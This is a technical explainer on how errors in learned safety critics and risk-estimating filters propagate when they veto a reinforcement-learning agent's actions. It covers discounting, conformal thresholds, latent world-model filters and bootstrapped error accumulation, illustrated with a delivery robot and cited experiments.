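# How errors in learned risk estimators propagate when they veto an agent's actions

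## How a learned risk estimate vetoes an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward, which is higher the better the task is going. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

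Trial and error on a physical machine can cause damage. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which records harm. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when the agent has failed (a walking robot has fallen, a car has hit the kerb) and 0 otherwise. Engineers can use records of past costs to train a risk estimator, a function that scores how likely an action is to lead to failure. A safety filter compares this score with a limit and either allows the action or refuses it, which is called a veto. The action the policy chooses is the proposed action, and the action the filter allows is the executed action.

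For example, a delivery robot in an office building might reach a junction where it can take a short corridor, ten time steps long, or a long detour. Its operators permit a failure risk of up to 10%, where failure means a fall or collision that ends the delivery. The corridor's true risk is 2%, so with a perfect estimator the robot would take the corridor every time.

### The safety critic and the threshold

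Some risk estimators predict only one step ahead. A learned cost model is trained on labeled examples to predict the immediate cost or failure status of a state or action. This is enough when harm closely follows danger, but harm often comes later. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. To be useful, a warning has to come at the earlier action that brought the car into that state.

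A safety critic is a risk estimator that carries the warning backwards in time. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined theirs, part of a method called SQRL, by a recursion:

Q(s, a) = 1, if s is a failure state

Q(s, a) = γ × E[Q(s′, a′)], otherwise

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and a′ the next action. E is the average over possible next states and actions, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. A state one step before certain failure gets the value γ, a state two steps before it gets γ², and so on. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out that if γ is 1 and episodes end at the first failure, Q is exactly the probability of ever failing.

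When the discount factor γ is below 1, the critic's output is lower than the probability of a fall. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and the true risk rises to 25%, with any fall coming ten steps after the robot enters. With γ = 0.9, a critic with no training error outputs 0.25 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 8.7%, so the veto allows the action because the score is below the 10% limit. The rest of the delivery robot example uses γ = 1, so that the critic's scores are probabilities.

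In practice the critic is a neural network, and nobody knows the true average on the right-hand side. Training moves the network's output for a recorded state and action towards 1 if the state was a failure, and otherwise towards γ times the network's output for the next step, usually computed by a slightly older copy of the network. Using one prediction as the target for another is called bootstrapping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train partly on direct labels, which record whether a simulated four-legged robot stayed up over the next stretch of steps.

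The risk of an action depends on the policy that chooses the next action, a′. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so even a careful step is soon followed by a reckless one. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic fitted to all of that experience becomes too pessimistic, because it attributes later harm to the careful step. They therefore fit it to the behaviour of the policy with the filter switched on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) instead labels an action by whether a fixed backup manoeuvre can still rescue the system afterwards. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assumes the best continuation any policy could achieve, and scores the worst harm along the way rather than a probability. "True risk" is therefore defined only once we specify what the agent does next. For the delivery robot,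 it is the risk of entering the corridor and then carrying on with the filter in place.

The veto itself is one comparison. Write Q̂ for the learned estimate and ε for the threshold:

execute the proposed action a if Q̂(s, a) ≤ ε; otherwise refuse it.

Srinivasan and colleagues show the effect of ε in a simulated task much like the corridor, where a narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two pits of lava and a longer path goes around them. The agent took the longer path when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. They also prove that the filter keeps the discounted probability of failure at or below ε, under assumptions that include an exact critic.

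### Vetoes and limits on average cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to meet an overall cost limit, without vetoing individual actions. In the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost per episode below a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

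An average can also hide what an operator cares about, such as how often the delivery robot enters a forbidden area at all. Suppose policy A enters it in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 time steps each time, an average of 0.5 forbidden steps per episode. Policy B enters it in 20% of episodes for a single step, an average of 0.2. A limit of 0.3 on the average admits B and rejects A, while a limit of 10% on the probability of entering at all admits A and rejects B. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, though one can conservatively stand in for the other. The probability of entering is never larger than the expected number of forbidden steps, so capping the average at 0.1 guarantees the 10% limit. That cap also rejects policy A, even though A enters the area in only 1% of episodes.

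A veto works on single actions while the agent is running. It is easy to combine with a cost term in the policy's training objective, and SQRL uses both. FAITH keeps safety out of the task policy's objective and leaves it to the action filter.

### Why learn the estimate at all

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning (2024)* distinguishes explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, which need a learned function because the system is too complex for an accurate formula. "Stay half a metre from any wall" is an explicit constraint. Keeping a four-legged robot from falling is an implicit one, because a fall is easy to recognise but the conditions that lead to it are hard to specify. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ask the designer only for a signal that says whether a state is a failure, and the critic learns what leads to failure.

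Where engineers know the equations of motion, they can compute a filter from them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main families of methods. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis determines, for every state, whether any sequence of controls can still avoid failure. Control barrier functions assign each state a safety margin and limit how fast that margin can shrink. Reachability gives the more complete answer, but the usual method stores a value at every point of a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for a car on a race track, whose state has five quantities, and they put the practical limit at about six quantities.

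FAITH learns a filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In a simulated task where the robot had to walk while avoiding a protected region, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward that the unfiltered policy earned. But the filter isn't proven safe, and Zhang and colleagues describe their critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys verified filters, which may refuse safe actions but never pass an unsafe one, provided their model covers everything the real system can do.

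Computed filters make mistakes too, and learning adds new sources of error. One of the barrier functions that Wang and colleagues built for the race car ignored the limits on how hard the car can accelerate and turn, and it classified as safe many states that the grid solution did not. Computed filters also commonly err on the side of caution. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that permit an action only if a backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. Such a filter can override a policy that would have stayed safe by continuing, because it tests the backup and not the continuation.

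### What the filter executes instead

When a risk estimate vetoes an action, whatever the agent does instead is the fallback. Doing nothing is also an action and carries its own risk.

The filter can replace a vetoed action with another from the policy. SQRL draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and picks among the rest, favouring the ones the policy favours. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but also limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. Masking removes the forbidden options before the policy chooses, which is easiest when there are only a few options. At the junction, masking would remove the corridor from the robot's options.

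For continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle or a motor torque, the filter can move the proposal to the nearest permitted value. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) does this with a network trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The network predicts how much each component of an action would change a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, over one step. The prediction is linear in the action, so a short formula can give the smallest correction that keeps the signal within bounds, assuming only one limit binds at a time. The method gives no defined answer when no permitted action exists. FAITH replaces the formula with a network trained to make small corrections where it can, and otherwise to favour the action with the least predicted harm.

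Finally, the filter can hand control to a fallback. In *Recovery RL*, a second policy, trained only to lower the critic's score, acts whenever the task policy's proposal scores above the threshold. Sue and colleagues use a simpler version that executes whichever action the critic rates safest. Krasowski and colleagues also describe fixed failsafe controllers, which need no learned estimate. If the critic both issues the veto and picks the fallback, one bad estimate can corrupt both decisions.

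### False vetoes and false passes

A filter's error is either a false veto, where it refuses an action whose true risk is within the limit, or a false pass, where it accepts an action whose true risk is above the limit.

| | True risk within the limit | True risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within the limit: action executed | Correct pass | False pass |
| Estimate above the limit: action refused | False veto | Correct veto |

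Suppose the critic estimates the risk of the dry corridor at 14% when the true risk is 2%. This causes a false veto, and the robot makes a long, unnecessary detour. Now suppose the critic estimates the risk at 4% on the wet morning, when the true risk is 25%. The filter then makes a false pass by allowing the robot into the corridor.

The size of an error matters less than which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. A score of 9% for the dry corridor is more than four times too high, but it doesn't change the robot's route at this junction. If the true risk were 9%, a score of 11% would be nearly right but would still make the robot take the longer route.

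The outcome of one trip also doesn't show which cell of the table applies. A correct pass through the dry corridor ends in failure one time in fifty, and three out of four false passes on the wet floor end with the parcel delivered. Mootz and colleagues avoid this problem by studying systems without chance, where every action is either a hazard or safe. They can then directly count the share of hazards accepted and the share of safe actions refused. For a robot in a real building, someone would have to estimate both shares from many trips, without any outcomes for the trips that were refused.

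### The path of an error

A wrong risk estimate can cause errors in later estimates. If it triggers a veto, the replacement action changes the agent's next state, and therefore the data used to train the next estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the transitions that the filtered agent produces, since the task policy never acts on the world directly, so every intervention affects the training data. Errors can also spread without a veto. Bootstrapping uses each estimate in the training target for the estimate one step earlier, so an error is passed back even when it doesn't change the veto decision.

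At the junction, the critic estimates a 14% risk for the dry corridor, so the filter vetoes it and the robot takes the detour. The robot then logs the states it meets along the detour but records no new trips through the corridor. When the operators retrain the critic, its next estimate for the corridor rests on the same evidence that produced the 14%.

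## Miscalibrated estimates and the choice of threshold

A veto works as intended only if the risk estimate is on the same scale as the limit. A risk estimator is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies of failure. For every value p that the estimator outputs,

P(failure | Q̂(s, a) = p) = p

One in ten of the actions that a calibrated estimator scores at 10% ends in failure. Correct ranking is a separate property, which requires only that the riskier of any two actions always gets the higher score.

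If the delivery robot's critic outputs exactly half the true risk, it ranks actions perfectly, but a filter with a 10% threshold allows every action whose true risk is 20% or less. Operators who knew about the error could lower the threshold to 5%, and the filter would then allow exactly the actions whose true risk is 10% or less.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. Suppose the corridor floor is wet one day in five and the robot's sensors can't detect water. The true risk is 2% on dry days and 25% on wet days, which averages 6.6%. A critic that outputs 6.6% every day is perfectly calibrated, because 6.6% of trips end in failure. But with a threshold of 10%, the robot enters the corridor even on wet days, and with a threshold below 6.6%, it takes the detour every day. No threshold keeps it out of the corridor only on wet days. An estimator with the wrong scale is easier to fix, because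 moving the threshold can correct for it.

### How discounting shifts the scale

Discounting miscalibrates even a critic that has no training error. If an action leads to failure with probability p, and the failure comes n steps later, the critic outputs p × γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, the critic outputs 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, for an action that is certain to cause failure in 50 steps, so a 10% risk limit would allow the action.

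A failure that is certain to occur scores above the threshold ε only when it is fewer than ln ε / ln γ steps away. With ε = 0.1, the first veto comes 44 steps before the failure if γ = 0.95 and 229 steps before if γ = 0.99. Whether 44 steps are enough depends on how quickly the machine can reach safety.

Discounting also distorts the ranking of actions, because failures come after different delays. If every delay were the same, discounting would shrink all the scores by the same factor, and a lower threshold would compensate. With γ = 0.95, an action with a 12% chance of failing on the next step scores 0.114, so the filter refuses it, while the certain failure 50 steps away passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 catches the certain failure, but it also refuses an action with an 8% chance of failing on the next step, which scores 0.076 even though its risk is within the 10% limit.

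Srinivasan and colleagues tune the threshold and the discount factor for each task in a preliminary training phase where failures do no harm. Tuning can produce a good filter, but the threshold is then specific to one critic in one task, and a value of 0.1 no longer means a 10% chance of failing.

Setting γ to 1 would solve the problem in theory, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount factor made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. They plotted the critics for their navigation tasks at several discount factors. With a higher factor, the score rose more gradually on the way to an obstacle, so the warning started earlier, but when they raised the factor too far, high scores spread over too much of the map. Ju and colleagues avoid the gradual fading by having their critic predict whether the robot will stay safe for a fixed number of steps, H. In principle, a failure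 at step H counts in full and a failure at step H + 1 doesn't count at all, so H partly replaces the discount factor.

### Setting the threshold from known hazards

Engineers can also stop relying on the scale of the scores. They can look at the scores that the estimator gives to known hazards, meaning actions that led to failure, and place the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Conformal calibration is a way of doing this that comes with a guarantee:

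1. Set aside n hazards that played no part in training the estimator, and score each one.
2. Choose δ, the largest acceptable probability that the filter accepts a new hazard.
3. Compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Let the threshold τ be the k-th smallest of the n scores.
5. Refuse every new action that scores τ or more.

In an experiment described below, Mootz and colleagues used 598 hazards and δ = 0.02. That makes δ(n + 1) equal to 11.98, so k is 11 and the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

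This works because a new hazard from the same source as the n old ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is below τ, which puts it among the k lowest. The probability of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. In the example, this bound is 11/599, or 1.8%. Since k must be at least 1, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, which is 49 for a limit of 2% and 499 for a limit of 0.2%. Collecting that many failures can be expensive on a physical robot.

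The argument depends only on the order of the scores. If a critic halves every risk, the threshold halves as well and the filter's decisions stay the same. Conformal calibration therefore corrects for a wrong scale, but it doesn't turn the scores into probabilities and can't correct a bad ranking. The 2% bound also doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. Even scores drawn at random would satisfy it, because the filter would refuse about 98% of all actions, including safe ones.

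The original limit ε caps the risk of each accepted action, whereas the guarantee's δ caps the share of hazards that the filter accepts. With δ = 0.02, a policy that proposes 1,000 hazards will get up to about 20 of them through on average, and a policy that proposes 100 will get up to about 2 through.

The main condition is that the old and new hazards are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This fails if the robot moves to a different building or its policy starts proposing different actions. Adaptive conformal methods, which keep adjusting the threshold during use, bound a long-run average instead. The bound is also an average over the calibration hazards the engineers happen to collect and the new hazards the robot happens to meet. An unlucky calibration set can therefore give a threshold that accepts more than 2% of hazards, and a filter can accept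 a large share of one rare kind of hazard if it catches nearly all of the common kinds.

### Calibrating one part of a filter

The guarantee covers only the score that the engineers calibrated, and a filter may use that score indirectly. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. The user gives the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain area. A learned function measures how similar a scene is to the picture, and any scene above a similarity threshold counts as a failure. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using pairs of images with known similarity. The veto, however, depends on a second learned function, the value function, which predicts how close the scene will come to the picture in future, even if the robot does its best to avoid that outcome.

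Agrawal and colleagues prove that the calibrated threshold carries over to the value function if that function is exact. Let ℓ be the safety margin of a scene, which is lower the more the scene resembles the picture, and let V be the value function computed from ℓ. V is computed by taking the worst margin over time, the best over the robot's actions and the average over chance, with weights that add up to 1. Lowering every margin by a constant c lowers each of these results by c, so the value function for the stricter margin ℓ − c is V − c. Comparing V with c after training therefore identifies the same unsafe states as retraining the whole filter with the stricter margin.

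Learned value functions have errors, and Agrawal and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover them. In a test on a simulated car, they calibrated the similarity threshold to catch 99.5% of failures. The car started from 250 states where an exact calculation showed that it could stay safe, and the learned fallback policy kept it out of the failure region 92.4% of the time. The guarantee covers recognising a failure but not steering away from one, so this result doesn't contradict it.

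Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, offer a guarantee about refusals instead. Their filter needs a known model of the system's motion. It simulates the proposed action followed by N randomly drawn continuations, and it vetoes the action only if all N end in failure. Let r be the largest acceptable chance that another random continuation would have been safe, and let β be the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Then it is enough to draw

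N ≥ (2/r) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

continuations. For r = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757.

This guarantee depends on how the filter samples continuations. Park and colleagues compared two sampling methods in a field of obstacles, and both met the bound at r = 0.1. The first method vetoed the same forward motion at 4,672 positions on a test grid, and the second at 5,730. In an example run, the second method also left the robot stuck before it reached its goal. Its samples clustered around a single route, so it missed safe routes elsewhere.

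### Why some errors survive every threshold

Many recent filters take camera images as input and use a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Its encoder compresses the images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent, and another part predicts how the latent will change. A latent safety filter bases its decision only on the latent and the proposed action.

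If two situations have the same latent, the filter has to treat the same action identically in both. If that action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them at any threshold. This happens with the wet and dry corridors if the encoder drops the information about the floor.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which the state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The hidden number x₂ grows exponentially from any nonzero start and never affects x₁. The system's true safety is (1 − x₁) − c × x₂, where c is a positive constant, and a negative value means the system is unsafe. Two copies of this system both start with x₁ = 0, but x₂ starts at zero in the first and slightly above zero in the second. The latent stays at 0 in both copies, but the first remains safe while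 the second becomes more and more unsafe. The world model predicts the latent exactly in both, so checking it for prediction errors doesn't distinguish them. Neither does any later calibration, because the two copies produce identical records of latents and actions.

This result holds only if the hidden quantity can grow without limit and the danger grows with it. If the hidden quantity settles on its own, or the danger levels off, a finite safety margin can compensate for the information the encoder drops. *Latent Safety Filters* calls the size of this margin the fiber defect. It is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state, among reachable states that share one latent. In tests with learned encoders for balancing a pole on a moving cart, the fiber defect indicated which encoders could support a useful safety bound, but the world model's prediction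 error did not.

### Measuring the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot's logs usually don't contain. Mootz and colleagues therefore define the overlap, which needs only recorded transitions with each action labeled as safe or a hazard. Two images almost never give the same latent, so the method first groups similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

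The overlap is the minimum share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, including all the safe transitions in it, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

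Suppose there are three cells. The first holds 40 safe transitions and no hazards, the second 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and the third 10 safe transitions and nine hazards. The filter has to refuse the second and third cells, so the overlap is 60%. The single hazard in the second cell accounts for 50 of those 60 percentage points.

The example also shows that the overlap rises with cell size, because larger cells are more likely to contain a hazard. A trained classifier isn't bound by the minimum, because it takes the latent itself as input and can separate safe transitions from hazards within one cell. The overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how many safe actions a particular filter will refuse.

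### A maze with a movable block

Mootz and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block stands at a random place in the maze. The camera images show the block, but the other readings give only the ball's position and velocity. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the five pushes or while braking to a stop afterwards.

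The experiment compared three latents. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the planner also used this latent. The second came from the same kind of world model, but trained to predict the safety labels as well. The third came from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, while the planner kept the original world model. For each latent, the filter used a small classifier with a conformal threshold at δ = 0.02.

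| | World model's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

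All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, the rate set by calibration. But the filter that used the world model's own latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because it caught nearly all the others, which involve only the walls.

To check whether each latent encoded the block's position, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in where the block stood, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent was right about both scenes in 10% of the pairs, and the filter on the separate safety latent was right about both in 86%.

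Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the separate safety latent removed most of these contacts and kept the success rate at 72%. The other two filters mostly stopped the ball. With them, the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within the time limit in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% with the filter on the separate safety latent.

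The difference in refusals between the filters depends on how strict the limit is. At δ = 0.002, the three filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. At δ = 0.2, they all refused about 4%. A poor latent therefore adds the most refusals of safe actions when the operator wants to accept very few hazards.

Lost information doesn't explain all the refusals. Mootz and colleagues also trained the same classifier on the simulator's full state, including the block's exact position. At δ = 0.02 it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate safety latent. The filter on the world model's latent refused 30%, but the planner reached only 39% of its goals with that filter and 74% with the full-state one. Which safe actions a filter refuses seems to matter at least as much as how many. A filter that can't locate the block may refuse the same useful move every time the planner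 proposes it.

The comparison has weaknesses too. The separate encoder had a different network architecture from the other two, so its advantage may not come only from how it used the safety labels. The first two latents each came from a single training run, and all the results are from one maze.

The 2% bound doesn't apply to the planner. The calibration hazards came from episodes of random actions, and a planner heading for a goal proposes different actions, so the hazards during planning were not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. More episodes ended in wall contact with the separate safety latent than with the other two filters, perhaps partly because the ball kept moving in more of the episodes and had more chances to hit something.

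### When the sensors don't show the danger

A separate encoder can keep information that the world model discards, but it can't recover what the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two such situations with a robot arm. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, the sensors show a failure once it has happened but give too little warning.

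To test the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72 °C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. Ordinary accuracy would have understated much of the problem. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but its accuracy was only 63% when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight. They estimated that a colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, compared with 80% for an infrared image.

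They then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan helps, but the colour images still didn't show the current temperature.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heated up while it was inside a hot area, but the colour images showed the damage only after it had left. A filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where the images showed no damage. A filter trained on both colour and infrared images learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated.

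For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not the bottle's contents. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a risk below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model did so only once. Kim and colleagues call the camera-only model miscalibrated, but this test includes only movements that ended in a spill, so it measures missed hazards rather than calibration. Even a calibrated estimator sometimes assigns a low risk to an action that then fails.

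They used the 50 spills to set conformal thresholds at δ = 0.12, which gives k = 6. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and only 0.02 for the camera-only model, because the camera-only model had given so many real spills low scores. In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the arm spill rice 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

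## How errors accumulate through training targets and over an episode

A conformal guarantee of 2% applies to one decision about one hazard, but small errors can add up in two ways. During training, a critic learns each prediction from later ones, so bootstrapping passes an error in one prediction back to all the earlier ones. During an episode, the robot makes many decisions in a row, and the filter can make another error at every new hazard.

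### A small bias in every training target

Take a chain of states without failures, where the training target for each step is γ times the critic's prediction for the next step. Suppose that each prediction ends up higher than its target by a constant amount b. If the prediction for the next step is too high by e, the current one is too high by b + γe. Going back n steps from a state whose value is exact, the error is

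b × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = b × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

As the chain gets longer, the accumulated error approaches b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.005 and γ = 0.95, it approaches 0.10, which equals the delivery robot's entire risk limit. The filter then refuses almost every action that carries any real risk.

Without discounting, the error has no such limit and grows to n × b. The delivery robot's critic uses γ = 1, so if 24 steps of the delivery remain at the junction, a bias of 0.005 per step raises the dry corridor's estimate from 2% to about 14%, which is enough to cause the false veto described earlier.

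Errors stop accumulating at a failure, because the training target there is the label 1 and contains no prediction. If every step has a probability p of ending in failure, the error settles at b/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.05, that is 0.051 instead of 0.10. Bootstrapping therefore adds little error to predictions made just before a failure. It adds the most to predictions made long before an episode ends, which are the ones early warnings depend on.

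Engineers can also clip the critic's output to between 0 and 1, but a score that is off by 0.10 can still fall within that range. Clipping can even create a bias. In a state with no risk, it removes negative errors and keeps positive ones, so errors that would have averaged out raise the average score. Where failure is almost certain, it lowers the average score in the same way.

### Why the training loss can stay small

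A residual is the difference between a prediction and its target. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, prove that without discounting, and if the final value is known, the error at any point in a deterministic chain is exactly the sum of the residuals from there to the end. This holds for any critic at any stage of training. Training, however, minimises the average squared residual. A residual of 0.005 contributes a square of only 0.000025 to that average, whether the residuals cancel out along the chain or all have the same sign.

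The table compares two critics with the same training loss. One has a residual of +0.005 at every step, and the other has residuals of +0.005 or −0.005 at random. For the second critic, the table gives the typical size of the error, which grows with the square root of the number of steps.

| Steps to the end | Constant, γ = 1 | Random, γ = 1 | Constant, γ = 0.95 | Random, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
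| 10 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.016 |

Real critics probably fall somewhere in between. A neural network tends to give similar estimates for similar states, so neighbouring residuals often have the same sign. Xu and colleagues show that this correlation makes the total grow faster.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a simulated combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a critic that bootstrapped after every step with one that did so after every 64 steps. The two had similar residuals, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end of the chain. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little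 or not at all.

In a similar test, Xu and colleagues lengthened the chain from 512 to 4,096 states, and the one-step critic's error grew by three orders of magnitude. With a constant bias at each step, eight times as many steps could multiply the error by only eight, so the residuals must also have grown. Both experiments used critics that predict rewards. A safety critic passes errors back in the same way, but its values stay between 0 and 1, so the effect may differ greatly in size.

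Bootstrapping less often can also introduce error, because a 64-step target includes whatever the agent did during those 64 steps, even if its current policy would act differently. When Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the recorded follow-up actions with wrong ones, the 64-step critic's error rose sharply. Their method extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several alternatives. This method had the lowest error on the lock at every length, but it relies on the critic's own ranking of actions.

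### Reckless behaviour in old data

A safety critic's old training data can contain behaviour much more dangerous than anything the agent would do now. Suppose 30% of the recorded trips through the dry corridor come from early training, when the robot fell on 42% of them, and the rest come from the current filtered policy, which falls on 2%. The average fall rate is 0.3 × 42% + 0.7 × 2% = 14%. A critic fitted to these records correctly estimates the risk across this mixture, but it vetoes a corridor that the robot can now cross safely.

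SQRL's remedy is to train the critic on filtered behaviour, using a small store of recent episodes. During pre-training, Srinivasan and colleagues also have the agent choose actions that score just below the threshold, to give the critic more data where its decisions are closest. On a simulated four-legged robot, continuing to train the critic in this way reduced falls during pre-training and significantly increased the reward afterwards.

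The remedy makes the risk estimate depend on the filter's own vetoes. A robot driving quickly towards a staircase is at little risk if the filter always stops it at the edge, so the critic learns a low score for the approach. If a later update to the critic removes the veto at the edge, the low score for the approach becomes wrong too. Conversely, a false veto of a useful escape move makes the actions leading up to it more dangerous, so the filter may start refusing those as well.

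SQRL's code also departs from its theory, which calls for a training target based on a next action that has passed the filter. Srinivasan and colleagues instead draw that action from the unfiltered policy, because the critic initially overestimates risk so much that it rejects most safe actions. The targets therefore include some actions that the filter would have rejected, which tends to raise the estimated risk.

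FAITH can use old data without this problem because its target takes the next action from a separate backup policy, trained to choose the least harmful action, rather than from the recording. Zhang and colleagues therefore deliberately keep a large store of old experience, including unsafe moments. However, a low score means only that a safe continuation exists, and the robot still has to find it.

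### Mistakes over a whole episode

Suppose that an episode lasts 60 steps, the policy proposes a hazard on one step in six, and the filter passes 2% of hazards. The filter then faces ten hazards per episode. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If every false pass ends in failure, 18% of episodes fail. If only one false pass in four does, about 5% fail.

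The mistakes are often not independent. If the ten hazards are nearly identical, such as repeated attempts to cross one wet patch, the filter gives them nearly the same score and passes either all of them or none. Then only 2% of episodes contain a false pass, but each of those contains ten. The average is 0.2 false passes per episode whether the mistakes are independent or not.

Correlation between errors can also make the accumulation worse. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, one filter with a 2% target accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. An episode with ten independent hazards of that kind would contain at least one false pass 80% of the time. A fixed filter also gives the same score whenever it receives the same input, so if it wrongly passes a hazard on a robot's daily route, it will do so every day.

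False vetoes also accumulate. A filter that refuses 16% of safe actions will refuse about eight of the other 50 proposals in the episode. One false veto usually does less harm than one false pass, but a robot that stops eight times may not finish its task.

### What SQRL's safety proof needs

Limiting the immediate risk of each action doesn't prevent risk from building up. With a limit of 1% per step, the total over 60 steps can reach 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. A safety critic is meant to solve this, because each of its scores covers the rest of the episode. Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that SQRL's filter keeps the discounted probability of failure within the threshold ε rests on four assumptions:

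1. The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. The probability that an action leads directly to a given failure state is either zero or greater than ε.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets later.
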